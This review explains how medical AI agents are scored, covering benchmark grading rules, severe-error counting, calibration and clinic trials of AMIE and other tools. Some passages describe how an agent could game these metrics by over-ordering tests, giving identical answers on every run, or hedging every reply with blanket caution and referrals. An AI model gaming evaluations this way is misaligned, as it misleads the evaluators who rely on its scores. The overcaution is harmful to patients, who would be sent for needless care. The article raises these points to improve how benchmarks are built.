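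MIRA's instructions told it to list every drug, but physicians could write "continue home meds", a common shorthand in emergency departments that the metric counted as zero matches. For a patient on ten medicines, an agent that listed them all scored 100%, while a doctor who continued them all with that phrase scored 0%. The referee concluded that the gap measured "compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence".

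The researchers replied that they had asked physicians to prescribe the medicines individually, but accepted that some had used the shorthand because the admitting doctor usually writes the full list later. In the revised version, they gave full credit for "continue home medications" and similar phrases, and reported results under both the strict rule and the new one.

The new rule is probably too generous, because a doctor can write "continue home meds" without asking what the patient takes, and someone else still has to compile the list. MIRA did more of the work if the hospital wants a complete list in its software, but the shorthand may be enough if the question is whether the patient would receive the right drugs.

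It is unclear how far the revision narrowed the gap. The referee wrote that, even with the new credit, the board-certified physicians diverged from the record in 11.5% of decisions. If that figure covers the same decisions as the original metric, the physicians matched the record 88.5% of the time, and the gap shrank from about 90 points to less than 10. But the researchers described their results as "largely unaffected" by the change, so the 11.5% may measure something else.

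The referee also asked whether the physicians diverged from the Boston doctors because they chose acceptable alternatives or because the simulation gave them too little information. In the first case, a metric that counts only the Boston record as correct would penalise good decisions.

The main text of the published paper gives only MIRA's own results for home medicines, which were 95.2% recall and 99.6% precision. The agent copied the list accurately and seldom added drugs to it.

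### PrIME-LLM and the failed differentials

The grading rule also affects how to read a widely reported finding about differential diagnosis. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes an April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* that tested 21 language models on 29 published cases. The researchers released each case in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had the full information. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential.

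The researchers gave each model the information for the next stage even if it had failed at the differential. A model could therefore miss the right disease at first and name it easily once it had the laboratory results.

#### What counted as a failure

The cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and used select-all-that-apply questions, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*. Medical students scored the responses against the manual's answer keys.

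This format makes a big difference if one mistake fails the whole question. Suppose a question offers six diseases, and a model makes the right decision about each with a probability of 75%, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all six right is:

0.75^6 ≈ 18%

The model would fail 82% of such questions while making three-quarters of the individual decisions correctly. With partial credit, it would score 75%.

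Mass General Brigham doesn't define a failure, but the study's overall scores suggest that partial credit changes the results considerably. Those scores use a measure called PrIME-LLM, which combines accuracy in five domains: differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous reasoning. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* explains that each domain is one point on a radar plot, a chart with spokes running out from a centre. The score is the area of the polygon that joins the five points, divided by the area for perfect accuracy.

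If the spokes are evenly spaced, two neighbouring points and the centre form a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies. Adding up the five triangles gives:

score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

Here *a* to *e* are the accuracies in order around the plot, each between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model failed 80% of differentials, got no partial credit for them, and was perfect in the other four areas. Its polygon score would be (3 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 5, or 68%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both scored 78%, which requires at least 45% on the differential even with perfect scores in the other areas. The polygon must therefore be based on a more generous measure than the share of differentials that avoided failure, probably one that gives partial credit.

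The models were probably weaker at this stage, though. If GPT-5 had scored 95% in each of the other four areas, the formula would put its differential score at about 63%. That is much lower than its accuracy on final diagnoses, but gives a very different impression from a failure rate above 80%.

A differential's grade also depends on the scoring rule. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit for any list that contained the right disease, but the same list could fail under an answer key that requires several other diseases that the list omits.

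Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, calls differential diagnosis part of the "art of medicine" that AI can't yet replicate. The reported figures are weak evidence for his claim because Mass General Brigham gives no physician scores on the same questions.

#### The order of the spokes

The polygon's area doesn't reliably expose uneven performance that an average might hide, although Mass General Brigham says it does. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) similarly describes the area as representing balanced accuracy. All three invented models below have an average accuracy of 80%.

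| Accuracies in order around the plot | PrIME-LLM score |
|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 64% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 65% |
| 100%, 50%, 100%, 50%, 100% | 60% |

The second and third models have the same five accuracies in a different order, but their scores differ by five points. Two weak areas lower the score less when they are next to each other, because fewer of the triangles then include a weak point. The second model also outscores the perfectly balanced one.

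The order of the five areas is arbitrary, so a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is better. The scores also look lower than the accuracies they are based on, since a model equally accurate in all five areas would need accuracies of 80% to 88% to get the reported scores of 64% to 78%. Reporting the five accuracies separately, or the lowest of them, would show uneven performance more clearly.

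### Grading whole answers with checklists

Along with a diagnosis, a doctor's written answer often includes which tests to order, what treatment to start and when the patient should seek urgent help. OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of realistic health conversations, grades such answers by checking whether they meet each of a set of criteria written by physicians. HealthBench doesn't test an agent's ability to investigate a case, because each conversation ends after one reply and the model can't order tests.

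*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to 2,500 Chinese cases from 36 specialties. The tasks include differential diagnosis, treatment planning and patient education. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria. For the man with the fevers, one criterion might require an answer to recommend a *Brucella* antibody test, and another might require it to prescribe two antibiotics together.

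A judge model, GPT-5.1, grades one criterion at a time. It receives the case, the response and the criterion, and returns true or false with a short reason. If its output is unreadable, the criterion counts as unmet.

#### How often doctors agree

Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians grade the same responses from 11 models. One group had 90 members, most of them residents, and the other had 45 doctors who were more senior. Together they provided 82,500 pairs of decisions.

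The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, as HealthBench does. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for criteria that were met and the F1 for those that weren't, so both kinds count equally. Macro-F1 between the two groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the responses.

Each group marked slightly more than half of the criteria as met. With such an even split, a macro-F1 of 0.772 means the groups agreed on roughly 77% of decisions, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.54. That kappa is well below SDBench's 0.70 and 0.87, although those compare doctors with a judge model. Doctors can agree more easily on whether a response names the right disease than on whether it explains a follow-up plan clearly enough.

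The doctors disagreed most often when a response was broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One doctor might give credit for the implied advice, while another might require the response to state it.

#### A stricter judge

GPT-5.1's average agreement with the two groups of doctors was 0.759, almost as high as the groups' agreement with each other. But it was much stricter, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups. Good agreement with doctors therefore doesn't guarantee similar scores.

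Zheng and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' grading decisions. Its agreement with the two groups averaged 0.826, higher than the groups' agreement with each other. Because it learned from many physicians, it may have picked up their shared standards without any one person's inconsistencies, so its higher agreement doesn't mean it grades better than a doctor.

On the full benchmark, the two judges' rankings had two of the top three models and four of the top five in common. Changing the judge would therefore alter absolute scores more than the broad ranking, which is reassuring for comparisons between models. Comparing models with physicians, however, requires the same judge to grade both.

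#### What physicians' own answers scored

Physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians graded their answers. The answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 language models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria across the full benchmark, even though GPT-5.1, a stricter grader, graded them.

The models' lead is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the judge was strict. The selection of cases also worked against the models, since the researchers removed cases on which three earlier models had scored above 50%. But the lead is in how many of the listed points an answer states explicitly. A doctor who answers in a few sentences leaves out much that they know, while a language model will readily write a page. Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' scores to set a threshold and didn't design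 the study as a contest between physicians and models.

Their main score, CACS@10, gives a response no credit for meeting nine criteria or fewer. Credit then rises evenly from the tenth criterion to the thirtieth:

credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

A response that meets 10 criteria scores about 5%, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. The threshold is meant to stop models from earning points for scattered details while missing the substance of a case. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 32.9%, although it met 52.1% of the criteria. The models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on clear communication, but only 38.8% of the case-specific ones.

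The physicians' median answer met nine criteria, so at least half of their answers would have scored zero on CACS@10. A low CACS@10 score is therefore poor evidence that a model is worse than a physician.

All 30 criteria also count equally, so omitting the warning to seek emergency care lowers a response's score no more than omitting a minor detail. Zheng and colleagues leave weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

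## Measuring the errors that harm patients

Diagnostic accuracy counts every wrong diagnosis equally. Mistaking one mild rash for another lowers a doctor's accuracy as much as sending home a patient with a brain bleed. To measure safety, researchers have to decide how much worse the second mistake is, and then collect enough serious mistakes to compare systems.

### When the less accurate system is safer

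Suppose two systems diagnose the same 100 patients.

| System | Correct | Harmless errors | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 18 | 2 |

System A is five points more accurate. To compare the harm, let a harmless error cost 1 unit and a missed emergency cost *w* units. A's errors then cost 5 + 10*w* and B's cost 18 + 2*w*, so B does less harm if:

5 + 10*w* > 18 + 2*w*, or *w* > 13 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6

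A "harmless" error might lead to a wasted appointment, while a missed emergency might be fatal. Almost anyone would put *w* far above 1.6, so its exact value doesn't matter here. It would matter if B had missed nine emergencies instead of two, because B would then be safer only if *w* were above 13, and reasonable doctors could disagree about whether it is.

Scoring longer answers presents a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues describe HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning an answer can make up for one missed criterion by meeting others. A reply that explains a sudden headache well but never tells the patient to call an ambulance could still get a respectable score.

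### Why severe errors are hard to count

A good system makes few severe errors, so its results on a benchmark of ordinary size may include none even if its true rate is well above zero. If a system makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases, its chance of making none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A result of no severe errors in *n* cases is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

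The limit is roughly 5% for a set the size of SDBench's 56 held-back cases and about 1% for all 304 cases. Even if an agent made no severe errors on 304 cases, a hospital that used it on 20,000 similar patients a year couldn't rule out 200 severe errors a year. Similarly, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent that has failed every attempt at a task may still have some chance of completing it.

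Only cases in which an error was possible count towards *n*. If ten of 304 patients had an emergency and the agent caught all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of emergencies. Comparing two systems takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing severe-error rates of 2% and 1%, researchers would need roughly 2,300 cases per system, far more than SDBench or the MIRA study used.

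Experts also disagree about severity. Nobody treats a benchmark patient, so they have to guess what an error would have led to. If an agent fails to suggest a *Brucella* test for the man with the fevers, one reviewer might call the error severe because the infection could damage his spine. Another might call it moderate because he would presumably come back in two weeks, still feverish.

Models that grade harm may be no better. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which model judges' absolute scores agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa) of about 0.042. Each model was consistent with itself, so some of the disagreement may come from judges using the scale differently. To address this, *No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of models that produces 35 scores for each answer. Averaging reduces random differences, but it can't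 correct a mistake that all the models share.

Omissions are the hardest errors to measure. A grader can mark a dangerous dose in an answer, but to catch a missing *Brucella* test, the grader needs a list, written in advance, of what the answer should contain. Without such a list, an agent that refuses to give any advice would be scored as safe.

### NOHARM

The NOHARM benchmark provides such a list for 100 patients. According to the latest version of *First, do NOHARM*, from July 2026, the researchers picked ten cases in each of ten specialties from Stanford's electronic consultations, the kind of case PhysicianBench also uses. Specialists chose ten small changes to each case that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. This produced 1,100 tasks, but scores on versions of the same case are closely correlated, so by the usual formula the tasks carry about as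 much information as 115 to 185 independent cases.

Eight language models proposed possible actions for each case. Physicians merged and checked the proposals, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
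| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | None | ⅓ |
| 3 | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

The main score is F1, with recall and precision weighted by severity. Suppose the man with the fevers needs three things: an antibody test (rated 9), longer cultures (8) and advice to avoid unpasteurised cheese (7). These ratings correspond to weights of 24, 8 and 1, which add up to 33. Recall is 97% (32 ÷ 33) for an answer that omits only the cheese advice, but 27% (9 ÷ 33) for one that omits only the antibody test. Without weights, both would have a recall of 67%.

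The researchers chose the weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, so the 24-to-1 ratio does not estimate how much worse a severe error is for the patient.

#### How much the raters agreed

An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Otherwise it drops one level, so the reported rates of severe error are probably too low.

The raters agreed on 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, but ratings of 7, 8 and 9 counted as agreement. Three doctors who gave those ratings would agree that the patient should have a test, yet disagree completely about whether skipping it was a mild, moderate or severe error. The 95.5% is good evidence that the raters agreed on what to do, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how severe the errors were.

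#### What the models got wrong

Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. That figure would be lower in a clinic that mostly sees mild illnesses, because every patient here had a problem that a doctor thought worth a specialist's time.

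More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the rest were harmful recommendations. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, but she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 cancelled the next dose, called for her oncologist and referred her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

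Some of the recorded omissions may not be real. An automated grader matches each answer to the list, and the researchers acknowledge that it may mark an action as missing when the answer only implied it. On a sample of 1,410 decisions, the grader agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.78).

The researchers also warn that these rates describe the selected cases, and don't estimate how often patients would come to harm.

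#### Generalist physicians on the same cases

In a randomised study, 101 board-certified physicians in general specialties each wrote plans for six of the cases. They used search engines and reference works but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. The same grader scored the plans.

Access to AI improved the physicians' scores, but *First, do NOHARM* describes the improvement as small compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the leading models. Physicians messaged the supplied chatbot for only 222 of the 404 responses where they could have used it, and averaged 1.8 messages when they did. They also left out good advice it gave them. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, they would have outscored GPT-5.4.

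As with other checklists, models gain from spelling out routine steps. Models also proposed the actions on this list, so a sensible idea that only a doctor would think of might earn nothing. Specialists approved the cases and rated every action, which limits the second problem. An earlier version of the paper also reported that counselling made up a larger share of the physicians' errors than of the models' errors, and diagnostic tests a smaller share. The physicians' lower scores therefore don't show that they were equally far behind at diagnosis.

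In that version, the best physician answers, taken together, matched the best model. Selecting the best answers after grading overstates the physicians' performance, but the result shows that generalists could produce safe plans for these patients.

#### What general benchmarks predicted

General test scores may not help a hospital choose the safest model, especially among the better ones. The earlier version of *First, do NOHARM* compared models' severe-error rates with their scores on tests such as MedQA and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. A typical general benchmark accounted for 53% of the variation in severe-error rates across all models, but only 9% among the better half.

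Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when the scores being compared lie close together, and chance has a larger effect with half as many models. Still, general scores can help a hospital avoid a weak model but are nearly useless for choosing the safest of the strong ones.

### KlinikeBench

NOHARM requires only one written answer, so it can't measure whether an agent would ask the right questions first. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations that clinicians wrote. In each one, the agent questions a patient played by a language model, uses software tools to order tests or make referrals, and records a diagnosis, all within 32 turns.

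For strict success, an agent must make the right diagnosis, use every required tool, include the right details in certain orders, and ask about every topic on a must-ask list. A typical case has five required tools and four must-ask topics. If the man with the fevers mentioned the cheese unprompted, the agent would still fail unless it asked about food, because volunteered information doesn't count.

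| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required tools used | Must-ask topics covered | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.3 Codex diagnosed more patients correctly than GPT-5.4, but its strict success rate was less than a sixth as high. A hospital choosing between them on diagnostic accuracy would pick the model that skipped far more of the required steps. The tools are the main obstacle, and small omissions add up, as they do on PhysicianBench.

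#### What strict success leaves out

Skipping a required tool isn't always a clinical error. The program checks only whether the tool's name appears in the log. Some tools return default values or no result, so an agent could fail for skipping a step that would have given it no information. It could also pass after ordering the right test and ignoring the result.

An agent can easily pass this part by over-testing. The average case offers 10.7 tools and requires 5.8 of them. The software removes forbidden tools from the menu, and the strict score deducts nothing for unnecessary ones, so an agent that used every available tool would always meet this requirement if it had enough turns. Adding SDBench's prices or NOHARM's penalty for harmful actions would discourage over-testing.

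The turn limit also matters. When Fang and colleagues raised it from 32 to 45 on a set of 50 cases, Grok 4.7's strict success rose from 22% to 50%, while its accuracy stayed at 78%. The model had evidently been running out of turns before finishing the required steps. But with no limit, its strict success was only 30%, so chance may have raised the result at 45 turns.

Agents can also learn how to score well on a particular benchmark. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 1,235 successful consultations by stronger models. On 50 cases kept out of training, the share in which it used all the required tools rose from 3% to 33%, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 39%. Some of this improvement is better medical practice, but some probably comes from familiarity with the software and the checklist.

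Strict success measures completeness more than harm, because an agent fails equally whether it forgets a follow-up plan or misses a heart attack. Fang and colleagues also report no physician scores, and doctors might do badly too if they skip questions whose answers they can guess.

#### Changing the patient and the judge

GPT-5.4-mini played the patient in the main test and also judged whether the agent had covered each must-ask topic. Fang and colleagues replaced it in each role, testing eight of the models on 50 cases. They re-marked the same conversations when they changed the judge, but had to run new ones when they changed the patient. The last column averages the eight models' published scores.

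| Set-up | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini in both roles | 30% | 24% | 8% | 19% |
| Judge: GPT-5.4 | 32% | 24% | 10% | 21% |
| Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 22% | 6% | 15% |
| Patient: GPT-5.4 | 26% | 38% | 24% | 26% |
| Patient: GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 30% | 18% | 24% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the rankings are broadly stable, which is fair for separating strong models from weak ones, but the leader changes. GPT-6 Astra was six points ahead of Claude Opus 5 with the original patient and 12 points behind with GPT-5.4 as the patient.

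All ten substitute patients raised the average score, to between 23% and 26%. GPT-5.4-mini may therefore have been an unusually difficult patient, and the main results may understate what the agents could do. But each case counts for two percentage points in a set of 50, and scores seem to vary a lot between runs. In the turn-limit experiment, which apparently used the same 50 cases, patient and judge, Claude Opus 5 scored 34% instead of 24%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 20% instead of 8%. Differences that large could account for most of the effect of changing the patient.

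### Success on every run

A patient gets only one of the agent's possible answers, so variation between runs is a safety problem as well as a statistical one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often base an agent's score on a single run.

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep one that works. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, argues that pass^3 is the meaningful number for care because the work has to succeed for each case.

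*ReliabilityBench* (2026) explains that pass^*k* is the single-run success rate raised to the power *k* if runs are independent. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would succeed in all ten runs of a task only 35% of the time. In practice, some tasks tend to be easy for an agent and others impossible. If an agent always succeeded on nine-tenths of the tasks and always failed on the rest, its pass^10 would still be 90%. PhysicianBench's best agent fell between these extremes, succeeding on 46% of tasks in a single run and on 28% in all three runs.

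A developer could raise an agent's score on the all-runs measure by making it give the same answer to the same input every time, mistakes included. An agent that is right 46% of the time on single runs would then also score 46% on three runs, with no gain in medical knowledge. Varying the input makes this harder. NOHARM does this with ten altered versions of each case, and the models' performance fell somewhat even though the correct advice hadn't changed.

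### The worst of several answers

Pass^*k* requires a pass mark, whereas HealthBench uses a worst-of-*k* score for answers that earn partial credit. The model answers the same question *k* times, and only the lowest score counts. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that performance on HealthBench fell by a third on this measure.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) calculates a similar score from ten answers to each of 60 cases. It draws *k* of the ten at random, keeps the lowest score, and averages these lowest scores over the cases. Suppose nine answers to a case score 80 and one, which overlooks an emergency, scores 10. The ordinary average is 73. With *k* = 5, half of the possible draws include the bad answer, so the expected score is 45, and with *k* = 10 every draw includes it, so the score is 10.

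The same agent can therefore score 73, 45 or 10, and worst-of-*k* scores are comparable only if they use the same *k*. Keeping only the lowest score also makes the result more likely to reflect a judge's mistake. A judge that wrongly fails 2% of good answers has an 18% chance of failing at least one of ten good answers.

The obvious way to game this measure is to give cautious, generic advice. A model that ended every answer with "see a doctor today" would rarely give a disastrous answer, so its worst score would rise, but it would also send people with colds to the doctor unnecessarily.

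### Calibration

An agent can make its errors less dangerous by indicating which answers are doubtful. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Confidence matters most when an agent uses it to decide when to stop. In Sanghvi and colleagues' basic set-up, the agent could end the conversation once it was 95% confident, but GPT-4o got only 47.1% of cases right. If its confidence had been well calibrated, it could have reached 95% in at most about half of its conversations.

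KlinikeBench's software records the agent's confidence but does not use it to determine strict success. Fang and colleagues compare two agents on a patient with ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. GPT-6 Astra asked focused questions and gave a specific diagnosis with low confidence. The trained Qwen3-4B became incoherent towards the end, then gave a vague diagnosis with high confidence. Both passed, but a doctor reading only the recorded diagnoses would have wrongly trusted Qwen3-4B more.

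An agent can easily be perfectly calibrated without helping a doctor decide which diagnoses to check. If it is right 80% of the time, it only has to report 80% confidence on every case. The Brier score, where lower is better, deals with this by averaging the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct diagnosis, 0 for a wrong one).

Suppose a second agent, also right in 80 of 100 cases, reports 95% confidence in 80 cases and gets 76 of them right. It reports 20% confidence in the other 20 and gets four right. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

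first agent: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

second agent: (76 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95² + 4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2²) ÷ 100 = 0.07

The second agent is much more useful, because 16 of its 20 errors are in the 20 cases it marked as doubtful. The score still ignores severity, so its four confident errors could all be missed emergencies.

### Credit for asking for help

A doctor who isn't sure can refer the patient to someone else. A benchmark can allow for this by giving 1 point for a correct diagnosis, 0 for a referral and −*c* for a wrong diagnosis. An agent with a probability *p* of being right then expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering, so it should answer only if:

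*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 1, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, when it is more than 90% sure. This deferral rule works only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that it can judge how likely it is to be right.

It can also favor an agent that refers everyone. With a penalty of 9, an agent that always answers and is right 85% of the time loses half a point per case on average, while one that always refers scores zero. MIRA admitted every patient who needed a hospital bed, but this is weak evidence for the same reason, since a rule that admitted everybody would do as well. Benchmarks without healthy patients don't measure the harm from such caution at all.

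NOHARM partly guards against this because its raters can mark a needless emergency referral as harmful. But they considered only medical harm to the patient, not financial cost or the burden on the health system. Many wasteful actions therefore fall in the uncertain middle of the scale, where they carry little weight.

Choosing the right kind of help may be harder than choosing whether to proceed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on non-medical tasks in which they must decide whether to continue an analysis, divert it or stop. One agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, made every decision correctly on all three attempts in 31% of the tasks where it should have continued, and in none of the 18 where it should have diverted. Clinical agents might do better, but a test that offers only "answer" and "refer" wouldn't show whether they chose the right specialist.

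One remedy is to limit referrals to what a clinic could handle. For example, each agent might refer 20 of 100 patients, and researchers would count the severe errors among the other 80. They would also need to follow the 20 referred patients, because even when a referral is correct, a three-month wait can harm someone who needed treatment that day.

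## Results with real patients and working clinicians

Almost all the scores so far come from simulations or old records, where a wrong answer harmed nobody. Even Brodeur and colleagues, who used the charts of real emergency patients, tested the model after those patients had received care. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* states in a note to its results table that such findings "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care". Trials in which doctors use a model on written cases are closer to practice. Studies in working clinics are better evidence, and randomised trials that follow patients afterwards are the strongest.

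### Doctors with a model at hand

In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. Goh's team ran a similar trial on treatment decisions in 2025. That year, McDuff and colleagues tested a Google model on clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases and counted an answer as correct if the right disease was among the first ten it listed. The commentary's table gives the results of all three studies.

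| Trial | Physicians | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024: diagnosis, 6 cases | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025: management, 5 cases | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025: diagnosis, 302 cases | 20 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The models are now several generations old. Access to the model closed about a ninth of the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone in the 2024 trial, half of it in McDuff's study and about nine-tenths in the management trial. One possible reason for the difference is that doctors can improve a management plan by adding the model's suggestions, whereas to correct a wrong diagnosis they have to give it up.

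These trials support the benchmark finding that a model can outscore doctors on a complete written case. They also show that a hospital can't expect its doctors to match the model's score just because they have access to it.

#### Certified software for rheumatology

A 2026 trial called ALLIANCE tested a product, Prof. Valmed, instead of a general chatbot. According to RheumNow, Prof. Valmed is a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The trial's registry entry, in Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, describes the model as retrieval-augmented, meaning that it looks up relevant passages in a collection of texts before it answers.

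Kremer and colleagues recruited 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries and gave them standardised cases of suspected rheumatic disease. Half used Prof. Valmed and half used conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that top-1 accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional search. Physicians using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

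The percentages are consistent with groups of 42 and 40 doctors who each attempted three cases. If so, both groups went from 28 correct answers to 42, and a trial of that size could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

Both groups improved by about half after looking things up, and the group using the software did so in less than half the time, so Yesil Science's conclusion that the software only speeds up confident mistakes seems too harsh. More worrying, Kremer and colleagues also saw overconfidence and over-reliance among the doctors. The trial did not take place in a clinic, and the 112 seconds saved came from time spent looking things up, which may be a small part of a real appointment.

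The control group gained about 12 points, close to the 14 that references seem to have added for SDBench's physicians. ALLIANCE therefore supports the view that closed-book tests understate what doctors can do. It does not measure the gap between agents and doctors, because it compares two groups of doctors.

### AMIE before an appointment

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* comes closest to repeating a benchmark in a clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with an urgent care appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic in Boston described their problem by text to Google's AMIE up to five days before the visit. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to the patient, and the clinic received the transcript. Eight weeks later, three internists read each patient's chart and decided on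 the final diagnosis.

For the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, AMIE's first choice was correct in 56% of cases. The correct diagnosis was in its top three in 75% of cases and on its list of up to seven in 90%.

In the study by Tu and colleagues, AMIE interviewed actors and had a top-1 accuracy of 78% and a top-3 accuracy of 90%. With real patients, its top-1 accuracy was 22 points lower and its top-3 accuracy 15 points lower, even though the clinic version ran on a much newer model. Some of the drop may come from uncertain reference diagnoses rather than worse interviews. The actors' scenarios were designed to have a definite answer, but urgent care complaints often clear up before anyone proves the cause, and doctors confirmed the final diagnosis with a test in only 46 of the 98 cases.

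The 56% figure may also be too high, because the three internists didn't see AMIE's output but relied on charts written by clinicians who often had. Clinicians who had read the transcript said in 57% of their surveys that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. If AMIE suggested sinusitis and the clinician then wrote "sinusitis" without a test, the reference diagnosis was partly AMIE's own. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher on the untested diagnoses, though the difference could be due to chance.

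#### Against the clinic's own staff

Eight physicians graded AMIE's diagnoses and plans alongside those of the clinicians who saw the patients, with three graders for each case. They found no significant difference in the quality of the differential diagnoses, or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

AMIE outperformed physicians in the actor studies, but it did not outperform clinicians who could work normally. They could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the chat. This fits the earlier suspicion that typing to actors held the physicians back, but it doesn't show that AMIE would lose on equal terms. Also, 38 of the 100 scheduled appointments were with residents or nurse practitioners, not fully trained physicians.

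The grading also had flaws. The researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length, which usually meant shortening AMIE's. The graders offered a guess about who had written the answers in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The cost ratings give some reason to doubt that the savings on SDBench would carry over to a clinic. However, DxO is a different system and was designed partly to save money.

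#### What nobody tested

None of the 100 conversations met the criteria for being stopped, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Clinic staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study therefore did not test the risk of missing an emergency, which is the main focus of the safety benchmarks. Patients from about one in ten of the clinic's urgent care visits agreed to take part. They were younger than average and needed a computer to participate.

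The transcripts do support one benchmark result. AMIE became more confident as a conversation went on, but its confidence didn't predict whether it was right. Sanghvi and colleagues' agent, which could stop asking questions once its confidence reached 95%, had a similar weakness.

### A second reader in Nairobi

Most doctors who use AI will probably keep making the diagnosis themselves and have a model check it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, works this way. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, practitioners with three years of training and a supervised internship. A tool called AI Consult runs GPT-4o in the background of the record software and checks the notes as the officer enters them. It shows a green tick if all seems well, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

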